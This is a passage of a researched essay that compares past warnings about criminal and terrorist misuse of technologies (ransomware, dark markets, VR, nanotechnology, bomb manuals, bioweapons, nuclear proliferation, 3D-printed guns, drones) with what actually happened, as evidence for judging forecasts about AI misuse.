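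Very little happened for years. Criminals released a few crude extortion programs from 2005 onwards, but experts could often undo the damage. The crime became a large business only after September 2013, when criminals began using a program called CryptoLocker to demand payment in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. The US Justice Department estimated that CryptoLocker's victims paid more than $27 million in its first two months.

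This is ransomware, and it has grown enormously since. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $1.1 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and between $800 million and $900 million in each of the next two years. The FBI's complaint centre recorded only about $12.5 million in ransomware losses for 2024, which shows how few victims tell it how much they lost. UnitedHealth alone paid a $22 million ransom that year after criminals shut down its payments business, Change Healthcare. UnitedHealth put the total cost of the attack in 2024 at about $3.1 billion, and pharmacies across the country struggled to process prescriptions.

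Besides the financial harm, ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 elderly or disabled American patients over about five years, according to a 2023 estimate by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from comparing death rates at hospitals during attacks with those at other hospitals, but delays in emergency care could easily cause such deaths.

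Young and Yung gave no date for their prediction, but because they had a working program in 1996, a reader would have expected trouble within a few years. By that standard, their prediction came true late.

### Anonymous markets

Timothy May, a physicist who had retired early from Intel, was more specific about timing. In a short manifesto he wrote in 1988 and circulated widely in the early 1990s, he predicted that encryption would let strangers trade without learning each other's names, and that faster computers would make this affordable and unstoppable within ten years. They would buy and sell stolen goods and national secrets, he wrote, and there might even be markets for assassination. Unlike Freeh, May looked forward to most of this, because he wanted governments to lose their power to tax and control.

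No such market of any size existed when those ten years ended in 1998. Silk Road, the first big one, opened in early 2011. Its customers used Tor, free software that hides the locations of a website and its visitors, and they paid in bitcoin, mostly for drugs. Prosecutors counted about $183 million in drug sales on the site, which the FBI closed in October 2013. Larger markets followed, including Hydra, which served mainly Russian speakers and took in about $5.2 billion in cryptocurrency before German police seized its servers in 2022.

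May correctly predicted that such markets would exist and that closing one would not end the trade, but he overestimated their importance. In 2021 the United Nations drugs office estimated that the main dark markets sold at least $315 million of drugs a year, a tiny part of a worldwide trade worth hundreds of billions. Buyers still need someone to deliver the package, and most have a dealer nearby.

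### The missing piece

Neither ransomware nor anonymous markets were practical until criminals had a safe way to get paid. An extortionist in 1996 could demand a bank transfer, but the bank would know who received it. Card companies could reverse a payment. Cash had to be sent to an address, which is why the blackmailer of 1989 rented a box in Panama. An electronic currency called DigiCash hid the buyer's identity, but a seller had to deposit the money with a bank, and the company behind it went bankrupt in 1998. Criminals used another electronic currency, e-gold, until American prosecutors charged its owners in 2007.

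Bitcoin, which appeared in January 2009, removed most of these obstacles. No company runs it, so police have nobody to arrest or order to freeze an account. Users need not give a name, and nobody can reverse a payment. Every payment appears on a public list, so Bitcoin isn't fully anonymous, and investigators have become good at tracing payments. But being traced may do little to deter an extortionist in a country that will not extradite him.

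Silk Road needed Tor, which became public in 2002, as well as a means of payment. Ransomware became more profitable as hospitals and companies put more of their work on computers. A harm that needs several technologies can't arrive before the last of them. Public-key cryptography dated from the 1970s, and most of the rest was in place by about 2005. Bitcoin came last. Silk Road opened about two years after it, and CryptoLocker appeared within five years.

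Someone who scored these predictions in 2005 would have got them badly wrong.

| Prediction | What a forecaster could see in 2005 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Freeh, 1995: criminals will talk with impunity | Encryption had defeated none of that year's 1,773 taps | Encryption defeated 486 of 1,735 taps in 2025 |
| Young and Yung, 1996: extortion by encryption | A few crude programs, which experts could often undo | Victims paid more than $1.1 billion in 2023 |
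| May, 1988: anonymous markets within ten years | No market of any size, seven years after his deadline | Silk Road in 2011, then much larger markets |

In 2005, nine years after Young and Yung's paper and seventeen after May's manifesto, a forecaster could reasonably have counted both as false alarms. That would have produced too low a base rate for how often warnings about criminals and computers come true. Most warnings about AI misuse are less than seventeen years old, so counting them as false alarms now could lead to the same error.

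The forecaster could have done better by asking why the harm had not appeared. Its absence would have been good evidence against the prediction if criminals had already had everything they needed. But they had no safe way to collect a ransom, so its absence was very little evidence of what would happen once they had one.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction has failed can claim that it will soon come true with the help of some missing invention. A fair forecaster names the invention in advance and counts the prediction as a failure if the invention arrives and the harm doesn't follow. May's prediction of assassination markets fails that test. Anonymous payment has been available since 2009, and nearly all websites offering murder for hire have turned out to be scams that take the customer's bitcoin without carrying out a killing.

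## What became of the fears about virtual reality?

The harms that critics predicted from virtual reality (VR) depended on large numbers of people using it. A VR headset fills the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene that shifts as the head turns, so the wearer feels present inside it. Critics in the 1990s expected VR to cause addiction and isolation and to let people rehearse real violence. From about 2016, critics also feared psychological damage, sexual harassment and the collection of intimate data. Harassment turned out to be common among people who visit shared virtual worlds, but most people have never visited one.

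### Electronic LSD

*The Wall Street Journal* introduced VR to its readers on 23 January 1990, in a front-page article with the headline "A Kind of Electronic LSD?" McCrea (2016), in *When Virtual Reality was First the Next Big Thing*, reprinted it in full. The drug comparison came from VR's best-known promoter, Jaron Lanier, whose company sold the goggles and gloves. He wondered whether VR might be too appealing, and thought anti-drug campaigners might one day want to ban it. (By the following year he was complaining about the comparison.)

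Huw Jones, who taught computer graphics at Middlesex University, had a longer list of worries. In *A life-enhancing tool or a brain bashing device?* (Jones, 1995), he suggested that immersive games could be more addictive than home computers, to which some hackers were already addicted. He feared that people who seldom met face to face would stop trusting each other, and that virtual enemies would make war more acceptable. His best evidence was a British Army researcher's finding that 61% of users felt malaise, although only about one in a thousand vomited.

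Jones thought falling prices could make VR as common as the personal computer. In 1990 a pair of goggles cost $9,400 and a complete system up to $500,000. Cheaper arcade machines and home devices followed, but they were slow and blurry and made people queasy, and few people bought them. The best forecast in the 1990 article was about adoption rather than danger. James Clark, chairman of the company that made the computers Lanier's system ran on, thought goggles were too constraining to come into wide use, and he was right for at least the next 25 years.

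### A code of conduct

Facebook's Oculus, HTC and Sony released much better headsets in 2016, and the LSD comparison soon came back. Late that year, dozens of news outlets claimed that Microsoft was predicting or developing hallucinogenic VR. According to VRROOM's *It’s Time To Prepare Yourself For VR Panic*, they had misread a Microsoft blog post that used "hallucinations" as a metaphor and never mentioned LSD.

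Madary and Metzinger (2016), two philosophers at the University of Mainz, made a more careful case for concern in *Real Virtuality*, which proposed a code of ethics for VR researchers and advice for the public. They argued that VR differs from television and ordinary games because it can make people feel that a virtual body is their own. People also react to virtual dangers they know are harmless. In one experiment, volunteers' hearts beat faster when they stood on a ledge an inch and a half high while their headsets showed a deep pit. Some effects outlast the session. Volunteers who had flown through a virtual city like Superman for a few minutes were afterwards more likely to help someone pick up spilled pens. If so brief an experience can change behaviour, regularly practising cruelty in VR might make people behave worse.

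Madary and Metzinger worried most about long-term use, because scientists had only studied sessions lasting minutes. They suspected that heavy use might trigger depersonalisation, a lasting sense that one's own body is unreal, though they admitted they were speculating. They also expected sexual assaults on avatars, the figures that represent users in a virtual world. In 1993 a player in the text-only world LambdaMOO took control of other people's characters and forced them into sex acts, and at least one victim reported trauma. Madary and Metzinger thought that an attack on a body the victim could see and control would probably be far more traumatic.

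They didn't want general restrictions on VR. They wanted long-term studies, and they presented their concerns as risks of "widespread adoption".

In 2020 the VR researcher Mel Slater and colleagues published *The Ethics of Realism in Virtual and Augmented Reality*, which considered the risks of virtual worlds becoming harder to tell from the real one, such as that people might prefer the virtual world or feel distressed on leaving it. A year later, in *Beyond Speculation About the Ethics of Virtual Reality*, Slater called this literature "wholly speculative", including his own paper, and proposed experiments. One would give volunteers virtual alien bodies, have a virtual crowd treat them with hostility, and then test whether they had become more afraid of aliens. This would show whether VR can create a prejudice, without turning anyone against a real group.

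### After the headset comes off

The few experiments on violence and mental health give little support to the frightening predictions. In 1994 the psychologists Sandra Calvert and Siu-Lan Tan compared students who played a violent VR game with students who only watched. The players had more aggressive thoughts afterwards but were no more hostile. A Portuguese team led by Patrícia Arriaga reported in 2008 that a violent game increased aggression in a laboratory test, but that the VR device did not account for the increase. These tests use mild substitutes for real violence, a weakness they share with the research on violent games on ordinary screens.

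Carina Peckmann and colleagues tested the fear of depersonalisation in a randomised trial in 2022. Volunteers who had played a game in a headset reported more feelings of unreality straight afterwards than those who had played on a normal screen, but the feelings soon faded. Madary and Metzinger were right about the kind of effect, but their main concern was what happens to someone who spends four hours a day in a headset for five years, which a single session can't show.

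The comparison with LSD is easier to judge. Millions of people have owned headsets since 2016, so if VR often made users lose touch with reality, psychiatrists would have noticed by now. That prediction did not come true, though rarer or slower damage could have escaped attention.

### Harassment in shared worlds

Surveys of VR users consistently find a lot of harassment. The researcher Jessica Outlaw and the company Pluto VR surveyed more than 600 regular users. *Jessica Outlaw's Survey on Virtual Harassment* (Schultz, 2018) reported that about half the women and 36% of the men had experienced sexual harassment in VR. A later survey by the anthropologist Liudmila Bredikhina and the online performer Virtual Girl Nem drew 876 responses, according to grape Japan, and 57.8% of those who answered said they had been harassed, according to Otaku USA. People who have been harassed are more likely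 to answer a survey about it, so both surveys could exaggerate how common harassment is.

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin had a better sample, of 5,005 Americans aged 13 to 17. *Dangers of the Metaverse and VR for U.S. Youth* (Galoustian, 2024) reports that almost 19% had experienced sexual harassment in VR and 18.1% had experienced grooming or other predatory behaviour. These are probably percentages of the teenagers who use VR, because *For teens, virtual reality worlds aren’t all fun and games*, from Science News Explores, presents the figures for bullying and trolling that way. Only a third of the teenagers in the sample owned a headset.

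The most quoted figure came from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In 2021 it recorded eleven and a half hours of activity in VRChat, a popular virtual world, and counted 100 incidents that appeared to break Facebook's rules for VR. It publicised this as one incident every seven minutes. The arithmetic is right, but an observer in a crowded room records what everyone there does, so the figure is not a rate per user. The group, which wanted tougher rules for technology companies, also chose which rooms to visit and what to count.

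Police have recorded very few crimes involving VR. The NSPCC, a children's charity that campaigns for online safety laws, asked police forces about child abuse image offences. Forces in England and Wales had recorded almost 31,000 in 2021–22, and VR appeared in the records of only eight. The true number involving VR is surely higher, because police often did not note which technology an offender had used. In January 2024 newspapers reported that British police were investigating an attack by several men's avatars on the avatar of a girl under 16. She had no physical injuries, but officers compared her distress to that of a rape victim. English law defines rape and sexual assault as physical acts, so prosecutors would have needed some other charge.

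Madary and Metzinger were right that people would harass and assault each other's avatars. It is still unclear whether this hurts more in VR than in ordinary online games, as they claimed, because the surveys did not compare the two. Precautions may have helped a little. In February 2022 Meta began keeping avatars about four feet apart by default after women complained of virtual groping. But Hinduja and Patchin found that teenagers rarely used the available safety features.

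The fear about data can't yet be judged because outsiders can't see how companies use the data they collect in VR. Blake Harris, who wrote a history of Oculus, worried in Literary Hub's *How Worried About Virtual Reality Should We Be?* that companies would use what they learned about people in VR to show each person a different version of a supposedly shared world. The data are revealing enough that in 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues could pick individual players out of more than 55,000 with 94% accuracy, using only 100 seconds of head and hand movements.

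### Multiplying harm by exposure

*Exposure* means how many people use a technology, and how much. It limits how much harm the technology can do:

total harm = exposure × harm per user

*The metaverse* reports a survey of more than 5,000 Australian adults in late 2022 by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. About 4% had visited the "metaverse", or shared virtual worlds, in the past year, which would be some 680,000 people nationally. Of the respondents who had visited, 71% had a bad experience there, and 49% of that group said it had a moderate to extreme effect on their mental or emotional wellbeing.

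680,000 × 0.71 × 0.49 ≈ 237,000 adults

If half of Australia's 17 million adults had visited, and had fared the same, the result would have been much larger:

8,500,000 × 0.71 × 0.49 ≈ 3 million adults

A warning about the danger to each visitor would be equally accurate in both cases, but in one of them the harm reaches more than twelve times as many people. (The regulator counted *Minecraft* and *Fortnite*, which most people play without a headset, and the most common bad experience was being left out by other people. So these figures illustrate the formula better than they measure VR.)

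VR has done little harm in total, at least partly because few people use it. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that 21.9 million headsets were in active use in 2024, about one for every 370 people in the world. Some investment banks, as well as worried philosophers, had expected far more. In Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), the analyst Heather Bellini predicted an $80 billion market by 2025. The Omdia analyst Jijiashvili (2024) counted 6.9 million headset sales in 2024. Even at $500 each, those headsets and the $904 million that Omdia says people spent on VR content add up to about $4.4 billion. Bellini's forecast also covered business customers and augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real world, but these are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

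Sales have kept falling. Companies shipped 1.9 million headsets and display glasses in the first half of 2026, 38.7% fewer than a year before, according to Omdia data reported in *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (Sellers, 2026). Headset shipments alone fell about 49%. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports a much smaller fall in VR headset shipments, 18% in the second quarter, and attributes part of it to higher prices. Fear of VR probably had little to do with the decline, since most people who avoid headsets seem to find them expensive, heavy or nauseating.

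So the outcome mainly tests the forecast of adoption. Jones and Bellini expected VR to spread much further than it did. The small total is weak evidence about the separate forecast of danger. Madary and Metzinger made their warning conditional on widespread adoption, which did not happen, so it would be unfair to score the warning as a false alarm.

Exposure is also uneven. A third of American teenagers owned a headset in 2024 and 13% used one every week, so an American school could have a real problem with VR harassment even if the worldwide total stayed small. Exposure could also grow. Counterpoint Research found that shipments of augmented reality devices more than doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If millions of people start wearing these devices all day, the old worries about data could still come true.

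### The grey goo that never arrived

In the case of molecular nanotechnology, exposure was zero. The engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. These would be machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He calculated what would happen if one assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings:

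2^36 ≈ 69 billion assemblers

In less than two days, with enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler called the possibility that runaway machines would consume all life "gray goo". The fear reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that people should give up research into such dangerous technologies. (Newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later said he had never used the expression.)

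The doubling is correct, but nobody knew how to build the first assembler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that nobody ever would, because atoms would stick to the machine's "fingers" and the fingers would be too fat to work in so small a space. Drexler disputed this, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that nanotechnology factories would not need free-roaming replicators, and that people who deliberately built weapons were a bigger worry than an accident. Phoenix's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, expected molecular manufacturing within roughly a decade. More than twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

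The grey goo scare is a reason to doubt technologists who are confident about when a powerful machine will arrive. A sceptic can fairly cite it against predictions about AI systems that nobody has built yet. But it doesn't show how dangerous assemblers would have been, because nobody has ever had one to misuse.

### More than a billion users

AI has already passed the stage at which VR stalled and nanotechnology failed. More than a billion people use it, at least 45 times the number of VR headsets in active use in 2024. If each AI user were a tenth as likely to be harmed as each VR user, AI would still harm more than four times as many people.

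Counting users also understates how many people AI misuse can reach. A harasser in VRChat can reach only people in the same virtual world, but a fraudster with a cloned voice can telephone a pensioner who has never used AI.

Wide use of a technology doesn't prove that it does much harm, since nearly all users may be harmless. Violent video games were widely used too, and the predicted killers never appeared. Games are therefore good evidence about the danger per user, while VR is poor evidence because few people bought headsets. If AI misuse turns out to do little harm, it will be because few people misuse AI or because those who do achieve little with it, and poor headset sales are not evidence about either.

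## What happened when tools that could be used as weapons became easier to get?

Warnings about bomb manuals, 3D-printed guns and drones, like warnings about online fraud, concern people who already want to do harm and might get a better tool for it. They are therefore a closer match for AI misuse than media panics are.

Someone who wants to carry out an attack still has to get past several barriers, including a lack of skill, the difficulty of getting materials, and the police. A rough formula shows how these combine:

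expected attacks = people who want to attack × chance of having the skill × chance of getting the materials × chance of evading the police

Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out some kind of attack and that one in ten gets past each barrier:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 attack

A tool that gave all of them the skill would raise the total to 10. A tool that gave them instructions they could already find in a library would leave it at 1. (Real barriers overlap more than this, since skilled people are often better at getting materials too.)

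### Bomb-making instructions online

A truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995. Within hours someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The Senate held a hearing titled "Mayhem Manuals on the Internet", and Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching someone to make a bomb while intending or knowing that the student would use it for a crime. Congress asked the Justice Department to study the matter first.

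The Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) found that bombmaking instructions were easy to get online and in print, including at the Library of Congress. In at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996, investigators recovered instructions that the suspects had got from the internet. A White House summary, the Domestic Policy Council's *Report on Bombmaking Information on the Internet*, includes law enforcement's forecast that such information would "continue" to play a significant role in future terrorist acts. In *Bombs Away* (1997), the journalist Declan McCullagh called the report "Internet fear-mongering".

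The *Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics 1996* lists 14,484 bombings in the United States from 1985 to 1995, so the 30 in which the internet had featured were about 0.2% of the total. Few Americans were online for most of that period, but even if all 30 had happened in 1994 and 1995, they would have been less than 1% of those two years' bombings. Investigators don't always find out what a bomber has read, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

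Bombings then became much rarer, even as nearly everyone got access to the web. Police reported 1,562 in 1995. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) counted 353 in its *2024 Explosives Incident Report* and 254 in its *2025 Explosives Incident Report*. The later report gives the decline as 15%, not the 28% these figures imply, so ATF may have revised the earlier count. Explosions of all kinds, including accidents, killed 38 people in 2025. The old and new counts come from different reporting systems, and local police now report voluntarily, but more than four in five bombings would have to be missing from the 2025 count for there to have been no decline since 1995.

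Feinstein's proposal became law in 1999, but it probably isn't the reason. The law doesn't cover most publishers of instructions, and the Justice Department had warned that a publisher's criminal purpose would be hard to prove. The instructions stayed online. A more likely reason is that the internet helped bombers little more than a library did, and neither could give them explosives or practice. Since 2003, anyone who buys commercial explosives in the United States has needed a federal licence or permit. The Columbine killers, one of whom wrote about his homemade bombs on his website, had planned to blow up the school cafeteria, but their two main bombs failed and they killed their victims with guns.

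The Justice Department was still right that terrorists would use the material. In April 2013 two brothers who had followed instructions in an online al-Qaeda magazine bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The attack showed that the department's 1997 report was not just fear-mongering, although reading it as a forecast of many more bombings would have been wrong.

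### A biological attack by the end of 2013

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism's *World at Risk* (2008) predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". The commission, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, had spent six months on the question and interviewed more than 250 officials and experts. It thought a biological weapon was more likely to be used than a nuclear one. According to GW Today's *Former Senators Warn of Biological Weapon Attack*, the senators' reasons were that pathogens are available, easy to transport and hard to detect. The forecast attracted more attention and criticism than the commission's 15 recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission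 Issues Findings*.

No attack like the one the commission feared took place. In 2013 people posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Barack Obama and others, but the letters killed nobody. The commission had said that it was concerned with biological and nuclear weapons because they could kill the most people, so the Boston bombing, eight months before the forecast's deadline, did not fulfil the forecast. Prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, but American criminal law includes ordinary bombs in that term.

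The forecast's condition about decisive action is a better excuse. The federal biodefence budget had grown enormously after 2001, and better security may have led some plotters to give up. But the commission itself did not think governments had done enough. In January 2010 it repeated the forecast and gave the American government an F for its preparations to respond quickly to a biological attack (Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010).

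One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who said "more likely than not", since events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time. But 18 years have now passed. If the chance had stayed at 50% for every five years, the chance of getting this far without an attack would be small:

0.5^(18/5) ≈ 0.08, or 8%

So the commission's estimate was probably much too high, at least as a guide to the years that followed.

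It was also high compared with the past. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examined a database of incidents from 1990 to 2020 involving groups or individuals acting independently of any state. The database includes plots and threats as well as attacks.

| Type of weapon | Incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
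| Chemical | 434 | 965 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 |

Stricter definitions give lower numbers. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism after Covid-19, found biological weapons in only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a review of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, in which the only deaths were the five from the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that the man who sent those letters worked at an army biodefence laboratory. If so, he already had the skills and materials of a government programme and did not need biotechnology to become cheaper. (He killed himself before any trial, and a panel of outside scientists later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.)

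The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best example of how hard it is to kill large numbers of people with biological or chemical weapons without a government's help. It had hundreds of millions of dollars, trained scientists and a leader who wanted mass death. In the early 1990s its members repeatedly tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but nobody is thought to have become ill. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had only a master's degree, but in March 1995 the cult's nerve gas killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway and injured thousands.

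Aum failed, kept trying and eventually killed people, though sceptics often cite it as proof that such weapons are beyond amateurs. Money could buy equipment, but much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and can't easily get from a text. An AI system that answers a novice's questions might lower that barrier more than a manual can, but we can't infer how much from the cult's failures.

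Most people who want to kill don't need to solve any of these problems. In 2016 a man in Nice killed 86 people with a lorry. That is more than four times the deaths in Tin's table from 31 years of biological incidents, although one successful biological attack could completely change that total.

### Kennedy's twenty-five nuclear powers

President John F. Kennedy made a famous forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons on 21 March 1963, when four countries had them. In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, then raised the possibility of 25.

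Six countries had nuclear weapons in 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having them. India became the seventh with its first test in 1974. Pakistan and North Korea have since joined, so there are nine today. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them.

Kennedy's numbers were much too high, but he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he made his forecast conditional with the words "unless we are successful". People who repeat the forecast often leave out the condition. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes the sentence with an ellipsis in place of those four words. Gard is a retired general who was writing for an arms-control group, and he had no reason to make Kennedy look foolish.

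Governments then did much of what Kennedy wanted. Less than five months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every other country eventually promised not to build the bomb and agreed to inspections. The United States protected allies who might otherwise have wanted their own weapons, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret programmes. This is the clearest case of a prevention effect among the five, although prevention can't explain the whole gap. Some countries often listed as candidates, such as Sweden, had their own reasons to stop, including the cost.

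Nuclear weapons also never became easy to get. The hard part is producing the fissile material, which takes large, expensive plants that inspectors and satellites can find. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that the Graham-Talent commission called a "one-stop shop" for countries that wanted the bomb. Libya bought equipment and a weapon design from it but was still years from having a bomb when it gave up its program in 2003.

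Treaties could work here because the material was scarce and the buyers were governments, which had trade and allies to lose. A computer file that anyone can copy is not scarce, and the people who obtain it need not be governments.

### Guns from a printer

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the files for a pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic parts. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department made him take them down. Senator Charles Schumer warned that a terrorist or a felon could now "open a gun factory in their garage".

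For years, few criminals made or used 3D-printed guns. *3D Printed Gun-Related Arrests Double from 2022*, from a trade news site, mentions a single arrest in 2013, of a British man. Even that case was doubtful, because the police soon conceded that the suspicious objects might be spare parts for his printer. There were 108 arrests in the first half of 2023.

The number of printed guns recovered by police in American cities rose just as steeply. Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, collected records from 20 cities where police recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). The number doubled about every 14 months. Printed guns are still a small share of crime guns, since police in the wider study of more than 50 cities recovered nearly 350,000 guns of all kinds over five years. Some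 of the increase may also come from officers learning to recognise printed guns.

Police in other countries have noticed the same thing. Australian officers are finding more homemade guns, some of them largely printed, according to SBS's *Australia has strict gun laws but is now a hotspot*. In one week of October 2026, New Zealand police seized 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed parts, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). The second figure is less alarming than it looks because it counts parts, not complete guns.

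The delay occurred because early homemade guns were unreliable. Wilson's 3D-printed pistol was fragile and could be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. In October 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, partly to show that homemade guns worked. His guns kept jamming, and he never got inside, though he shot two people dead. By the early 2020s hobbyists had published far more reliable designs, and a decent printer cost a few hundred dollars. Police said the gun used to kill Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024 appeared to be partly 3D-printed.

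David Pucino, a lawyer at the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, told reporters that printed guns are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest. This is what the idea of uplift predicts. A printer adds little for a criminal who can easily buy a stolen pistol, but it may help a lot in places like Auckland or Manhattan, where strict laws make guns harder to get.

New York also offers some evidence on what policing can do. Its police track "ghost guns", untraceable weapons that people print or assemble from parts they buy. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that officers seized 10 in 2020 and 293 in 2025. By 10 August, they had seized 304 in 2024, 168 in 2025 and 199 in 2026. The police attribute the decline since 2024 to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and laws against shipping the parts into the city. They also say that printed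 guns are still increasing, which makes sense because a city can stop a parcel of gun parts much more easily than a download.

The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) compares the rise in 3D-printed guns to the early years of guns built from kits. Seizures of kit guns later fell in New York, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the number of printed guns will keep doubling.

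### Small drones

Aum Shinrikyo reportedly bought two remote-controlled helicopters in the early 1990s to use in attacks, but crashed both. In 2004 the Russian researcher Eugene Miasnikov warned that terrorists could turn small unmanned aircraft into weapons. But analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2008 that drones would be a "niche threat", because attackers usually had simpler ways to do the same damage.

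RAND's judgment was reasonable for the drones of 2008. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling a small drone for about $700 that a beginner could fly straight out of the box. DJI had designed it for people who wanted to take photographs, but making it easy for them to fly also solved the problem of keeping an aircraft in the air, which had defeated Aum.

Armed groups took only a few years to start using commercial drones as weapons. Tin and colleagues write that Islamic State began using them for reconnaissance and targeting in January 2017, but the group had filmed with them earlier, and one of its booby-trapped drones killed two Kurdish fighters in October 2016. By early 2017 its members were regularly using drones to drop small bombs on Iraqi troops in Mosul. Mexican criminal gangs followed, and Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 attacks with drone-dropped bombs in 2020,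 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 by mid-August 2023. In August 2025 a drone helped bring down a police helicopter in Colombia, and at least 12 officers died.

Islamic State and the gangs already had fighters, explosives and territory where the police were weak. They lacked only a reliable aircraft, so attacks multiplied soon after they could buy one. In 2017 DJI programmed its drones not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria, but by then the fighters knew what drones could do and could look for ways around the block. A lone attacker in a peaceful country still has to get explosives without alerting the police, which a drone does not make easier.

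Islamic State was also interested in drone attacks with chemical or biological agents. A drone would have helped it deliver such a weapon, but not make one.

### Long quiet periods

| Forecast | Verdict | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| 1963: 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s | Cannot be judged | Treaties, pressure on allies and scarce materials |
| 1997: terrorists will keep using online bomb instructions | Came true, without a wave of bombings | The internet added little to what libraries offered |
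| 2004: terrorists could use small drones as weapons | Came true late | Cheap, reliable drones from 2013 |
| 2008: a biological or nuclear attack by the end of 2013 | Did not come true | Few people had both the intent and the skill |
| 2013: criminals can make guns at home | Came true late, on a small scale so far | Better designs and printers by the early 2020s |

Media panics follow a different course. Millions of children were already playing violent games, so the absence of a wave of violence was strong evidence against the warnings. Criminals' failure to use printed guns between 2013 and 2019 was much weaker evidence against Schumer's warning, like the scarcity of ransomware before bitcoin. Criminals' failure to use the guns mostly showed that they worked poorly, and a sceptic who called the warning a false alarm in 2019 would have had to retract that in 2024.

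A quiet period doesn't always end in a sudden rise in misuse, though. Bomb-making instructions have been online for more than thirty years, yet bombings in the United States are far below their 1990s level. Bioterrorism has stayed extremely rare despite decades of progress in biology.

The difference in criminal use seems to depend on which barrier each tool removed. Drones and the better printed guns did the skilled part of the work for the user, and criminals adopted them within a few years. The bomb manuals supplied only information, so readers still had to find the materials and learn by trial and error. AI misuse could follow either course, depending on how much of the work the system does and which other barriers remain.

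## How often do lists of false alarms survive checking?

People who say that nearly all past alarms were false usually support the claim with a list, but few of these lists have been properly checked. In the most thorough check, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as genuine false alarms. That figure is too low to take at face value, but a fairer count still removes many of the cases.

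### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The three researchers were testing the complaint that the precautionary principle leads to rules against harmless things. The principle holds that governments may restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. Hansen and Tickner retold the study in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency in 2013. The team searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and articles that set out to debunk scares.

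The team then compared each case with the science, starting with international reviews, then national ones, and turning to journal articles only if there were no reviews. A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if it met two conditions:

- regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for instance with a ban or a warning label
- later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist

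The chapter lists every case with its category, which gives these totals.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
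| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

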